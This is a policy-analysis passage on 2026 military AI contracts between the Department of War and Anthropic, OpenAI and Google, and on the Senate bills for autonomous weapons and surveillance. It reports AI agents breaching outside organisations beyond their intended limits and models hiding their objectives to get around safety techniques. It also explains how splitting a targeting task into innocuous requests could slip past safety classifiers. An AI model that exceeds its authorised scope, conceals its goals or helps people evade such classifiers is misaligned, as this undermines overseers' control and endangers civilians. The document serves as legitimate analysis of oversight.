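In its February statements, Anthropic did not give error rates or say how reliable a model would have to be. Some later evidence comes from AI companies' reports about agents, models that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that people had misconfigured. OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken into another company's systems that month.

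Anthropic later acknowledged the problem in its prospectus for investors, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomy can lead to unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour inside the company could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls".

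These incidents matter for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to stay within the time frame and area its commander intended. A model that pursues a task past the limits its operators thought they had set could fail that requirement. But an agent with internet access and a broad goal can go wrong in far more ways than software that only classifies objects inside a fixed area. Engineers can also enforce some limits outside the model, such as by cutting power to the weapon when it leaves the area. The incidents are good evidence against giving a model wide discretion over force, but they do not show how often it would attack the wrong target.

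A simulated crisis would not show this either. It can test whether a model escalates when it could negotiate, but a model that does not escalate might still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. To assess a particular weapon, the department would need to test the model in that weapon, with poor visibility and an enemy trying to deceive it.

The prospectus is also weak evidence of how often models misbehave, because companies use risk disclosures to list what might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The prospectus is more useful for its warning about measurement. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A model could therefore become more accurate while its developer becomes less sure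 how it will behave, so high scores on target recognition would not be enough to answer the reliability objection.

### A condition for revising the ban

A ban with no provision for change could outlast Anthropic's reasons for it. A ban that expired on a fixed date could end before the models were ready. And if the contract barred autonomous weapons only "until models are reliable", the parties would simply argue about whether they were. A more durable clause would state what has to change and who decides whether it has. For example:

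> The department will not use the model in a fully autonomous weapon until two conditions are met. First, an evaluator chosen by both parties must find that the model, in that weapon and environment, wrongly attacks protected people or objects no more often than trained crews do. Second, the parties must have agreed in writing who will monitor the weapon and how that person can stop it.

The comparison with trained crews follows from Amodei's reference to the judgment of professional troops. However, an average error rate would not capture every danger, because a thousand copies of one model, unlike different crews, might all make the same mistake at once. The evaluator would have to test for shared failures, especially ones that an enemy could cause deliberately.

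The finding should also apply only to the version tested, because it may not hold for that model's replacement. If the evaluator cannot tell whether a model meets the standard, the ban should stay in place.

The department would probably object that an outside evaluator could delay a weapon it needed in a war. A deadline for the evaluator's decision would partly address that objection, as would a right to end the contract and use another supplier. Some delay would remain, and the department would have to decide whether the model was worth it. Anthropic did not propose such a condition in its public statements of February and March. Its offer of joint research came closest, since it implied that the company expected the ban to be revisited.

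### Whether a company gains a veto

Joel Thayer (2026) made the accountability objection in *In Claude We Trust?*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He wrote that no company "should be able to dictate the terms of war", especially not a rich one with an ideological agenda and a technology as powerful as AI.

Amodei (2026) had replied to this kind of complaint on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, which said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. He had already accepted that the department could choose another contractor, and he now offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the change. The company had little veto power if it was willing to help the department leave.

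The reply is less convincing about what happens while the contract is running. If Anthropic's classifiers can block requests and its engineers can watch queries, the company may have to interpret the ban in the middle of an operation. Whether it could lawfully block a request may depend on the contract. According to thezvi, both sides fought over the wording partly because they believed a clause permitting all lawful use would make it illegal to build a system that deliberately refused lawful requests. He did not vouch for that legal theory. If it is correct, a specific guarantee also gives the vendor permission to enforce it in software, and the department has reason to care about who controls that software.

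Anthropic's own warnings also help its opponents. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, points out that the company helped build the case that frontier AI is powerful enough to need non-proliferation controls, and that the government now argues that such a powerful technology cannot be left to a private firm. That is a good argument for public control over AI, but it does not show that existing law should be the only limit on officials, since a dangerous technology is also dangerous when they use it.

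### Published rules wider than the two exceptions

Anthropic's general usage policy goes beyond the two exceptions by also barring weapons design. The copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* extends that ban to "other systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". Read literally, this covers a missile that launches only with a person's approval.

The prospectus wording on surveillance is also broader. Freedom Bunker quotes the prospectus as banning "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance". This appears to include mass surveillance abroad, although Amodei had supported lawful foreign intelligence. The Freedom Bunker page is unsigned and may be a repost, so the quotation needs checking against the filing.

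The contract could make the two guarantees its only limits on lawful use, so that the department's lawyers would know which document prevails. They would need to know this even if Anthropic answered that its general policy governs ordinary customers and that it has had a separate one for government customers. Anthropic has said it supports all lawful national security uses apart from the exceptions, so it would have little reason to refuse such a term.

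### Other suppliers

Anthropic's refusal may not stop the department, because other companies may supply what Anthropic will not. Open MIC's *Anthropic and Washington* describes an analysis that found 32 privately held companies developing generative AI that is used by militaries or for sale to them. It also says Google, Meta and OpenAI have been removing earlier commitments not to let their AI be used for warfare.

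Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. A company can hold to that position whatever its competitors do.

A refusal can also affect what competitors ask for. Days after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI announced a revision to its agreement that would bar deliberate tracking of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Anthropic's negotiations had reportedly failed over a similar point. The timing suggests that the public dispute helped OpenAI get the term, though OpenAI might have sought it anyway.

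Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, although the company warned investors that the wider dispute might cause "material revenue losses". A start-up that earned most of its income from the department would find it much harder to insist on the same guarantees. If each vendor has to win its own guarantees, the limits on military AI will depend partly on which vendors can afford to lose the sale.

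## The case for lawful use combined with technical safeguards

OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, which lets the Department of War use the vendor's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI says it can still enforce its own limits because it controls how and where the models run. On this view, a vendor that operates the system does not need the department to agree on which lawful uses to ban.

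Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, defended the approach on LinkedIn. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes her account of the department's position: "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", but do not try to govern operations through a usage policy. Mulligan added that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". She has a point, because a clause works only if somebody notices a breach and objects, while a filter can stop a request as it arrives. The approach also seems to avoid the department's complaint about accountability, since the vendor decides only what its own product will do and sets no rules for commanders. In practice, though, a refusal may limit a commander in much the same way as a usage rule.

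OpenAI also has a political reason. In principles published in July 2026, it wrote that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". It wants companies to inform decisions about military AI, but not to make them alone.

### The weapons clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, posted on 28 February 2026, reproduces part of the contract. The excerpt begins by permitting "all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It does not identify the protocols, and the department presumably sets its own operational requirements, so neither phrase limits the department much.

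Under the next sentence, the system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control".

The excerpt does not define "independently direct". A model that picked a target and ordered a drone to hit it would presumably qualify, while one that proposed the target to an officer would not, even if the officer accepted it within two seconds. The answer is less clear if the model ranks ten targets and a separate program automatically fires at the top one. OpenAI could say that its model had in effect directed the weapon, and the department's lawyers could say that the other program had.

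The condition at the end of the sentence matters more, because it limits the ban to cases where some other rule requires human control. If no law, regulation or policy requires it, the contract allows the model to direct the weapon by itself.

That rule would most likely have to come from Directive 3000.09. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten who consulted a national security lawyer, found no statute specific to autonomous weapons. But the directive's general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not guarantee human control, because a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then have no way to call the weapon back. *All Lawful Use* also quotes the US government's description of "appropriate" as "a flexible term", whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function within a weapon.

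If "human control" in the contract means more than human judgment, the directive's general standard does not trigger the ban, and the sentence may bar almost nothing. If the two phrases mean the same thing, the sentence bars only weapons that the directive already rules out. OpenAI would still gain something in that case, because the department would breach the contract if it broke its own policy.

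Suppose the air force connects an OpenAI model to the anti-drone gun from the opening example and has an operator watch it. If the department concludes that this supervision satisfies the directive, the model may choose and shoot down drones without anyone approving the shots.

Similarly, OpenAI's limit on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a person's approval "under the same authorities". The excerpt then cites the 2023 directive by its date, which OpenAI says helps fix today's standards in place. It also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but this testing requirement does not oblige anyone to keep a person involved. The parties would have had little need to require testing for autonomous systems if the contract ruled those systems out.

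OpenAI's summaries leave out the condition. Its stated red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", and in July OpenAI listed the same words among its "contractual restrictions". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated them in late November. The text that the government blacked out could contain an unconditional ban. However, OpenAI introduced its excerpt as "the relevant language", so the conditional sentence is probably the one that applies.

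### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But according to thezvi, Anthropic already had comparable filters and engineers in place. The main addition was that OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, on servers that users reach over a network, and not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because these "would require edge deployment".

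Keeping the model off field devices rules out its use in some weapons. A drone that must keep searching for targets after the enemy jams its radio link cannot depend on a distant server, and neither can a missile that has to correct its course in a fraction of a second. The restriction also makes it harder to copy the model or remove its safeguards.

But what makes a weapon autonomous is that it selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, and the computer that does the selecting can be anywhere. *All Lawful Use* points out that people already steer drones remotely, and an AI in the cloud could do the same. For example, suppose a drone circles above a road and sends its video to a data centre:

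1. A model in the data centre finds the vehicles in the video and sorts them into civilian and military.
2. It compares the military vehicles with intelligence reports and picks one.
3. It sends the drone the vehicle's position and an order to attack.
4. Simple guidance software on the drone, from another supplier, flies it into the vehicle.

The remote model has chosen the target and ordered the strike without running on the drone. A delay of a few seconds would matter little if the vehicle were parked.

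Parts of this sequence are already in use or close to it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that AI can help determine whether vehicles on a drone's video feed are civilian or military. Glover cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that much of the kill chain, including identification and tracking, runs on large algorithms in the cloud. The Intercept cites an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by onboard machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips.

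OpenAI's claim is therefore too broad. Cloud-only deployment keeps its models out of weapons that must work without a connection, but they could still be used to choose targets for connected weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because any such work would have run in the cloud anyway. The restriction does not help against surveillance either. The Verge's source said that mass surveillance involves so much data that it would be virtually impossible to run outside the cloud.

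### The safety stack and cleared staff

The rest of the protection has to come from OpenAI's filters and staff. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply models with "guardrails off". It also says that controlling the deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. These are smaller models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and can block it from performing a task.

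A classifier could probably catch a request to choose which people in a video to kill. It would be less likely to catch the same task if a planner split it into separate requests to label the vehicles in the video, rank a list by military value, and plan a flight path. Each request looks ordinary by itself, and the classifier may have no information about how the answers will be used. Searches of purchased location data pose a similar problem, since a search for a kidnapped child and a search for a dissident can use the same query.

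It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request under a contract that permits every lawful purpose. Mulligan's account suggests that the department did not object to refusals. But in its drafts the department asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

*All Lawful Use* concluded that OpenAI's red lines could hold only if the company may block some lawful uses, and found it strange that OpenAI had not published the contract term that allows this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not clear this up. According to thezvi, he said both that it was not OpenAI's place to decide what the law allows and that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the department considered them legal, so whoever configures the filters has to choose between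 these positions.

The last safeguard is staff with security clearances. OpenAI promised engineers to help the government use the system, and safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". They might notice that a unit relies on the model for a task it does badly, or recognise a pattern of misuse that a classifier would miss.

OpenAI staff could be "in the loop" without approving what the model is used for, though. The Intercept reported that the contract document of 27 February provides for engineers who help government employees set up and use the system. These engineers have a support role and can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. If OpenAI's staff can also stop a use, the term that grants this power may be in the redacted section on system oversight.

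*All Lawful Use* cites a lawyer, consulted for the paper, who doubted that the department would let OpenAI's staff play a meaningful part in sensitive work. A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets but does not entitle them to see a particular operation. An engineer whose job is to make the model useful to a headquarters would also find it awkward to police that headquarters.

### The surveillance wording before and after 2 March

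OpenAI's original surveillance clause relied on existing law, much as its weapons clause did. It required any handling of "private information" for intelligence work to comply with a list of authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that a word like "unconstrained" is not "a complete prohibition" and leaves the leadership with options. Almost any limit on the monitoring might count as a constraint. The reference to private information left another gap, which according to Axios' *Scoop* would have let the department use the location, browsing and financial data that brokers sell.

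After a public backlash, Altman went back to Emil Michael, and on 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording. Thezvi reports that the two sides had negotiated the original deal between a Wednesday and a Friday. Altman told employees the company should not have rushed to announce it.

| | Text published on 28 February | Wording added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct barred | "unconstrained monitoring" | intentional "domestic surveillance", which includes "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
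| Data covered | "private information" | also "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Link to existing law | the ban applies "as consistent with these authorities" | still "consistent with applicable laws", but with a statement of what the department understands the limit to prohibit |
| The department's intelligence agencies | no exclusion in the excerpt | OpenAI says the department affirmed that they will not use the service |

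The new wording adds a specific guarantee to a contract that otherwise permits all lawful use. The law allows the department to analyze purchased data about Americans, but the department agreed to restrict that analysis, a few days after it reportedly refused to give Anthropic a similar assurance. The department can therefore accept limits beyond the law when it wants to. A Pentagon official instead told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

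The guarantee still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may exclude data about Americans that agencies collect while targeting foreigners. *All Lawful Use* says agencies may keep this data and later search it for a particular person. Carson, playing a hostile Pentagon lawyer as an exercise, argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply ongoing activity. On that reading, a single search for people who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would be neither. He also noticed that the parties wrote what "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit, rather than simply what it prohibits.

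It is also unclear how much of this is binding. Axios reported that the parties had not formally signed the new language when it came out, and the contract document that The Intercept later obtained has an earlier date, 27 February. The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether the exclusion of the intelligence agencies appears in the contract. Mulligan told one person who asked that she did not feel "obligated to share contract language".

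Even a binding exclusion would leave the rest of the department free to use the model. American law treats intelligence activities (under Title 50 of the US Code) separately from military operations (under Title 10), but legal scholars told Fortune (2026) that the distinction is increasingly blurry and that both can involve analysing the same data. The ban on using purchased data for surveillance is more useful because it applies whichever office runs the search.

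The parties did not change the weapons sentence, although they could have made it specific in the same way by adding, for example, "For the avoidance of doubt, no weapon will attack a target that the system has selected unless a person has approved that target." They may have left it alone because most of the backlash had been about surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", Glover reports.

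### Google's agreement

On 28 April 2026, Google confirmed that it had agreed to classified military use of its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web reported that, the day before, more than 580 employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal. The Pentagon uses the models through an API, which lets its own software send them requests. Classified uses can include mission planning and weapons targeting, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*.

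The contract's wording comes from a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post. In that report, the parties agree that the system is "not intended for" two uses and "should not be used for" them. The two uses are domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including "target selection", and the sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

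In some ways this covers more than OpenAI's weapons clause. It applies even where no other rule requires human control, and it mentions target selection, so it would cover the remote model that picked out a vehicle on the road. But "appropriate" is as flexible here as it is in the directive. The phrase about human oversight may also qualify the part about surveillance, which would make mass surveillance of Americans acceptable with appropriate human oversight. Google's public statement, quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), has the same ambiguity.

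"Not intended for" probably doesn't bind anyone. A company that labels a ladder as not intended for use as a bridge has described its product and may have protected itself if somebody falls, but the buyer has not promised anything. "Should not be used for" is closer to a promise, but contract drafters normally write "shall" or "will" to create a duty, as OpenAI's clauses do, and "should" to give advice.

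Google could answer that the words "the parties agree" make the sentence a mutual commitment, and that courts try not to read a clause as meaningless. That argument might have some force in a dispute. But another sentence gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", so if the department decides that the oversight of a lawful operation is appropriate, Google cannot overrule it. That sentence does not cover unlawful decisions, though, and Google might still be able to complain afterwards even without a veto.

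Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Legal experts cited by The Decoder also thought the safety clauses were unenforceable. Based on the reported wording, they are probably right, though other parts of the contract could make the clauses enforceable.

Google also seems to have given up much of the technical protection that OpenAI relies on, because the agreement reportedly requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google can still turn down particular projects, though it can reverse those decisions at any time. On the day Google confirmed the deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm programme.

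### The unnamed company's oversight clause

One of the agreements the department announced on 1 May may contain a broader limit. If the Associated Press's anonymous source described its oversight clause accurately, the clause requires oversight based on how the system behaves, whether or not another rule demands human control. It would also cover semi-autonomous missions, which OpenAI's sentence on weapons does not mention. But the public has only a paraphrase, in which there "should be" oversight, so the doubts about Google's wording may apply here too.

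The company could be any of the seven in the announcement. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its entry referred to the agreement it had already made public, so if the clause is OpenAI's, it must be in an unpublished part of that agreement.

Two of the others, Nvidia and Reflection, make open models, which the department could run on its own machines. Michael has called such models a priority. A vendor that hands over a model has no cloud service to shut off and no classifiers to screen requests, and the department could retrain the model to refuse less. The vendor's limits on use would then depend almost entirely on the wording of the contract.

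## The case for setting the limits by legislation

A contract limits only one vendor's model, and only while both parties keep the limit. Several members of Congress and scholars of international law therefore want legislatures and treaties to set the rules for military AI. At a Senate hearing in early 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told defence officials that they had "really no law" to guide them. "That's on us," she added, meaning Congress, according to a report on Newswav.

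Supporters of legislation agree with the Department of War that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use AI, but they want Congress to make those decisions. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" rule by memorandum, without a vote.

Leaving the rules for military AI to private contracts is also a problem because the people whom a weapon might kill, or whose movements a model might track, are not parties to those contracts. They usually cannot read or enforce them, and the parties can drop a protection without asking them. Vendors may also negotiate different terms, so the department might be free to use one company's model for a strike but not another's, and a civilian's protection should not depend on which model the air force has licensed.

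This objection is stronger against a company that sells a product and then decides how soldiers may use it than against one that declines to sell. A manufacturer that refuses to make landmines imposes no rule on an army that buys them elsewhere.

In late February 2026, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues asked in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* who gets to interpret the law when a company and an armed force disagree. They noted that the United States opposes new rules specific to military AI as barriers to innovation, while arguing that existing law is sufficient. In their view, the United States is taking advantage of a gap in the law that it helps to keep open. They still want contracts to state clearly which uses are permitted, as well as legal reviews of weapons and further talks at the United Nations.

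### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has tried to find out what the contracts allow. Warren (2026) first wrote to Hegseth on 23 March. She accused the department of retaliating against Anthropic and, citing a filing in the company's lawsuit, wrote that the department had accepted both of Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025. She asked for the full terms offered to Anthropic and OpenAI. She also asked how the department decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", and whether it uses AI to select targets. She gave Hegseth until 6 April to answer.

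On 6 July Warren wrote again, complaining that the department had still disclosed only that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She counted eight companies in the agreements of 1 May, including Oracle, although some accounts name only seven. She asked whether all eight had the same terms, whether any had received narrower language than the department offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She set a new deadline of 20 July. Any answer may have stayed private, because she asked for unclassified replies only as far as practicable.

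Warren defended Anthropic's limits, but her complaint about "all lawful use" rests on two gaps in the law that Congress could close. She pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department regularly acquires commercial data about Americans.

A congressional committee can subpoena answers that a single senator cannot compel. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees from 3 January 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, plans to examine contracts awarded to private companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

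### The Senate bills

Between March and June 2026, Democratic senators introduced at least five bills on military AI. The bills' main duties fall on the department, so a vendor would have to take them on only if its contract required it.

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Slotkin introduced on 17 March, would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, described this as a ban on firing such weapons to kill "without human authorization". That would be stricter than the bill's wording, because the directive's standard of appropriate judgment does not require a person to authorise each strike. "Supervision" should at least require someone to watch the weapon, though the bill does not define the term.

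Other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to comply with the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, so the department could not loosen that requirement by rewriting the directive.

The secretary could waive the weapons limits for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. He would have to certify that extraordinary national security circumstances required it and that the system was no more likely than trained operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. Congress would receive notice, including test results, within five days. This comes close to answering Anthropic's concern about reliability, but the official who wants the weapon would decide whether it met the standard.

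The bill is firmer on surveillance. It would bar the department from using AI to track people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", regardless of where the data came from. The ban would cover purchased records, and the secretary could not waive it.

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. The bill would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in its use of force or stop it. However, these requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". The qualifications presumably allow for weapons that must keep working after an enemy jams their communications. They would also let a manufacturer leave out a radio link and then argue that the design makes intervention inappropriate.

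The bill's testing rules are stricter. The department's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify any weapon that could select and attack targets without human supervision before the department fielded it. Independent testers would try to jam, spoof and manipulate the weapon, and the department would have to retest it after any significant software update. The bill also calls for records of target data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, so that investigators could review an attack afterwards. It expressly allows autonomous interceptors designed to operate under human supervision.

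Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. It would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons. It would also require that operators be able to deactivate a system that behaved illegally or in unintended ways.

The bill appears to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not. It sets two levels for weapons, with Level 1 covering those whose malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 those whose malfunction would pose moderate to high risk. The definitions do not specify what a person must do to prevent a malfunction.

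The bill would also give more power to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael. The 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before development. Under the bill, the under secretary alone would verify the weapon at that stage, and would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before it is fielded.

The bill lists ten exceptions, including one for operator-supervised weapons that target equipment, not people, to intercept sudden or saturation attacks. When such weapons guard a staffed base, the directive excuses them only from senior review. The bill would also exempt them from the statutory duty of human judgment. The directive would still apply, but the department could withdraw it. A separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment has no such exception, though shooting down an uncrewed drone probably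 does not count as lethal force.

Another exception would allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary would first have to review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then notify the congressional defence committees. The exception would apply if no committee objected within 30 days. That check may be weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress generally cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law.

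The surveillance provision has a similar problem. It requires a warrant but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If existing law allows the department to analyse purchased location data, the exemption may allow it too, and the statute would then contain its own legal-compliance clause.

Two other bills deal more directly with AI that helps people choose targets. Adam Schiff of California introduced one of them, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), on 8 June. It covers systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", and applies whenever the department designs, buys or uses them. According to The Debrief, autonomous weapons would have to operate within predefined areas, target sets and timeframes. But the bill covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous *weapon systems*, and the department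 could still argue that a language model that gives a staff officer a list of targets is not one.

The bill from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York seems to avoid this gap. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) says it treats "lethal targeting support" as a high-consequence decision in its own right. A designated person would need documented authority over each such decision and the practical ability to override or terminate the system.

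### The defence authorisation acts

Congress can pass parts of these bills through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language in the base text.

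The draft would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The department's operational testing office would check that the weapons work under realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so the office might lack the staff to carry out these checks.

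The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It directs the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI and to consider many of the issues in the Senate draft. But the House committee wanted the limits to extend to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

No section title in the Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), mentions a vendor's restrictions on use. The sections on competition in AI procurement and on supply-chain risk information could still affect how the department treats a vendor that asks for such restrictions.

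The fiscal 2026 act already contains an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy", which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable AI provisions. The name suggests it concerns waivers of the directive's senior review. A duty to report waivers would help Congress notice if the department granted them often, but would not prevent it from doing so.

The fiscal 2027 act may not pass in time. The House approved its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. A procedural vote to begin Senate debate had failed on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November, Greenberg Traurig noted. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. The text was still unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily reported doubts about the bill's support for a new autonomous warfare command. The bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

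Reed, a sponsor of the leading proposal, is in line to chair the Senate committee after that and would oversee the next draft. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. By 12 November, Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, well short of two-thirds in either chamber.

### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

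Britain has set its standard through policy. A 2022 Ministry of Defence statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American standard, this lets the amount of involvement vary with the circumstances. The requirement binds the ministry, but it applies to a supplier only if a contract includes it.

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, but the EU does restrict some of its defence funding. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people. This rule binds suppliers that want the money, but it does not stop a member state from paying for such a weapon itself or control how an army uses one.

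A treaty would bind the states that joined it, which would then have to impose duties on suppliers through their own laws or contracts. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for about a decade. The negotiating text of December 2025 describes them much as Directive 3000.09 does, as weapons that can choose and attack targets without an operator stepping in. Dorsey and colleagues reported that, as of late February 2026, states still disagreed about definitions, scope and whether they needed binding rules. They also warned that treaty talks could stall if Anthropic gave up its limits under government pressure, because other companies might conclude that responsible design was bad for business.

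### What a statute would change

A statute could limit every vendor's model at once. If Congress barred a use, a contract permitting "any lawful use" would no longer cover it. A start-up that depended on the department for most of its income would not have to negotiate the limit. The department would also have a single rule for all its models, which would address its complaint about conflicting rulebooks.

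How much a statute would achieve depends on its wording. If Congress copied "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive, the department could no longer delete the standard, but its officials would still decide in most cases what the standard required. An autonomous weapon that satisfies the directive today would probably satisfy such a statute too. Requiring a person to approve each attack on people would change more, but Congress would have to decide whether to exempt weapons that must react faster than a person can.

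The department says it already accepts the aims of Slotkin's bill. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that "operate without human involvement", Newswav reported. If so, a clear statute should restrict the department little now, and it would also bind a later secretary who disagreed with those aims. However, "human involvement" could mean launching the weapon, watching it or approving the shot, so the department could agree with the aim and still oppose a precise rule.

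Legislation is also slow. OpenAI and the department reportedly negotiated their original deal in three days, while Slotkin's bill had not become law nearly nine months after she introduced it. A later Congress could repeal a statute or add exceptions, but only by passing another law. The department can revise its own policy without legislation, and the parties to a contract can amend it in secret.

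### What contracts could say in the meantime

Until Congress acts, the department and its vendors still have to write something. A contract could include a specific guarantee that gives way to a statute on the same subject. For example:

> The department will not use the model to attack a person unless someone has approved that attack. This promise ends when a federal statute that sets rules for human approval of such attacks takes effect. A change in department policy does not end it.

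This clause would meet much of the objection to private rule-making, because a decision by Congress would override the vendor's limit, though a memorandum from the secretary would not. The department could offer every vendor the same wording, so that commanders had one rule to follow.

The clause carries risks for both sides. The temporary promise would last as long as the contract if Congress never passed such a statute, and the vendor would lose that promise if Congress passed a weaker rule. The vendor could ask to keep its own limit anyway, but it could no longer say that it was only filling a gap until Congress decided.

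The contract should also allow either party to share its full text with the congressional defence committees, with classified parts handled securely. Members could then see which limits the department had already accepted and use the wording of those limits when drafting the statute.

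## Whether a clause tied to current law survives a change in the law

The Department of War argues that existing law and policy restrain its use of AI. Anthropic's supporters answer that the department can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says its contract solves this problem without a flat ban by holding the department to the rules that existed when the two sides signed. Whether the contract does this depends on how it refers to those rules.

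### Two ways to adopt a rule

A moving reference, which follows the rule as it changes, might read:

> The department will use the model in weapons only as DoD Directive 3000.09 allows at the time of use.

A fixed-date reference might read:

> The department will use the model in weapons only as the 25 January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 allows, even if the department later amends, replaces or cancels that version.

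The last part of the fixed-date clause matters because a date alone may identify an edition of a document without committing anyone to follow that edition after a newer one appears.

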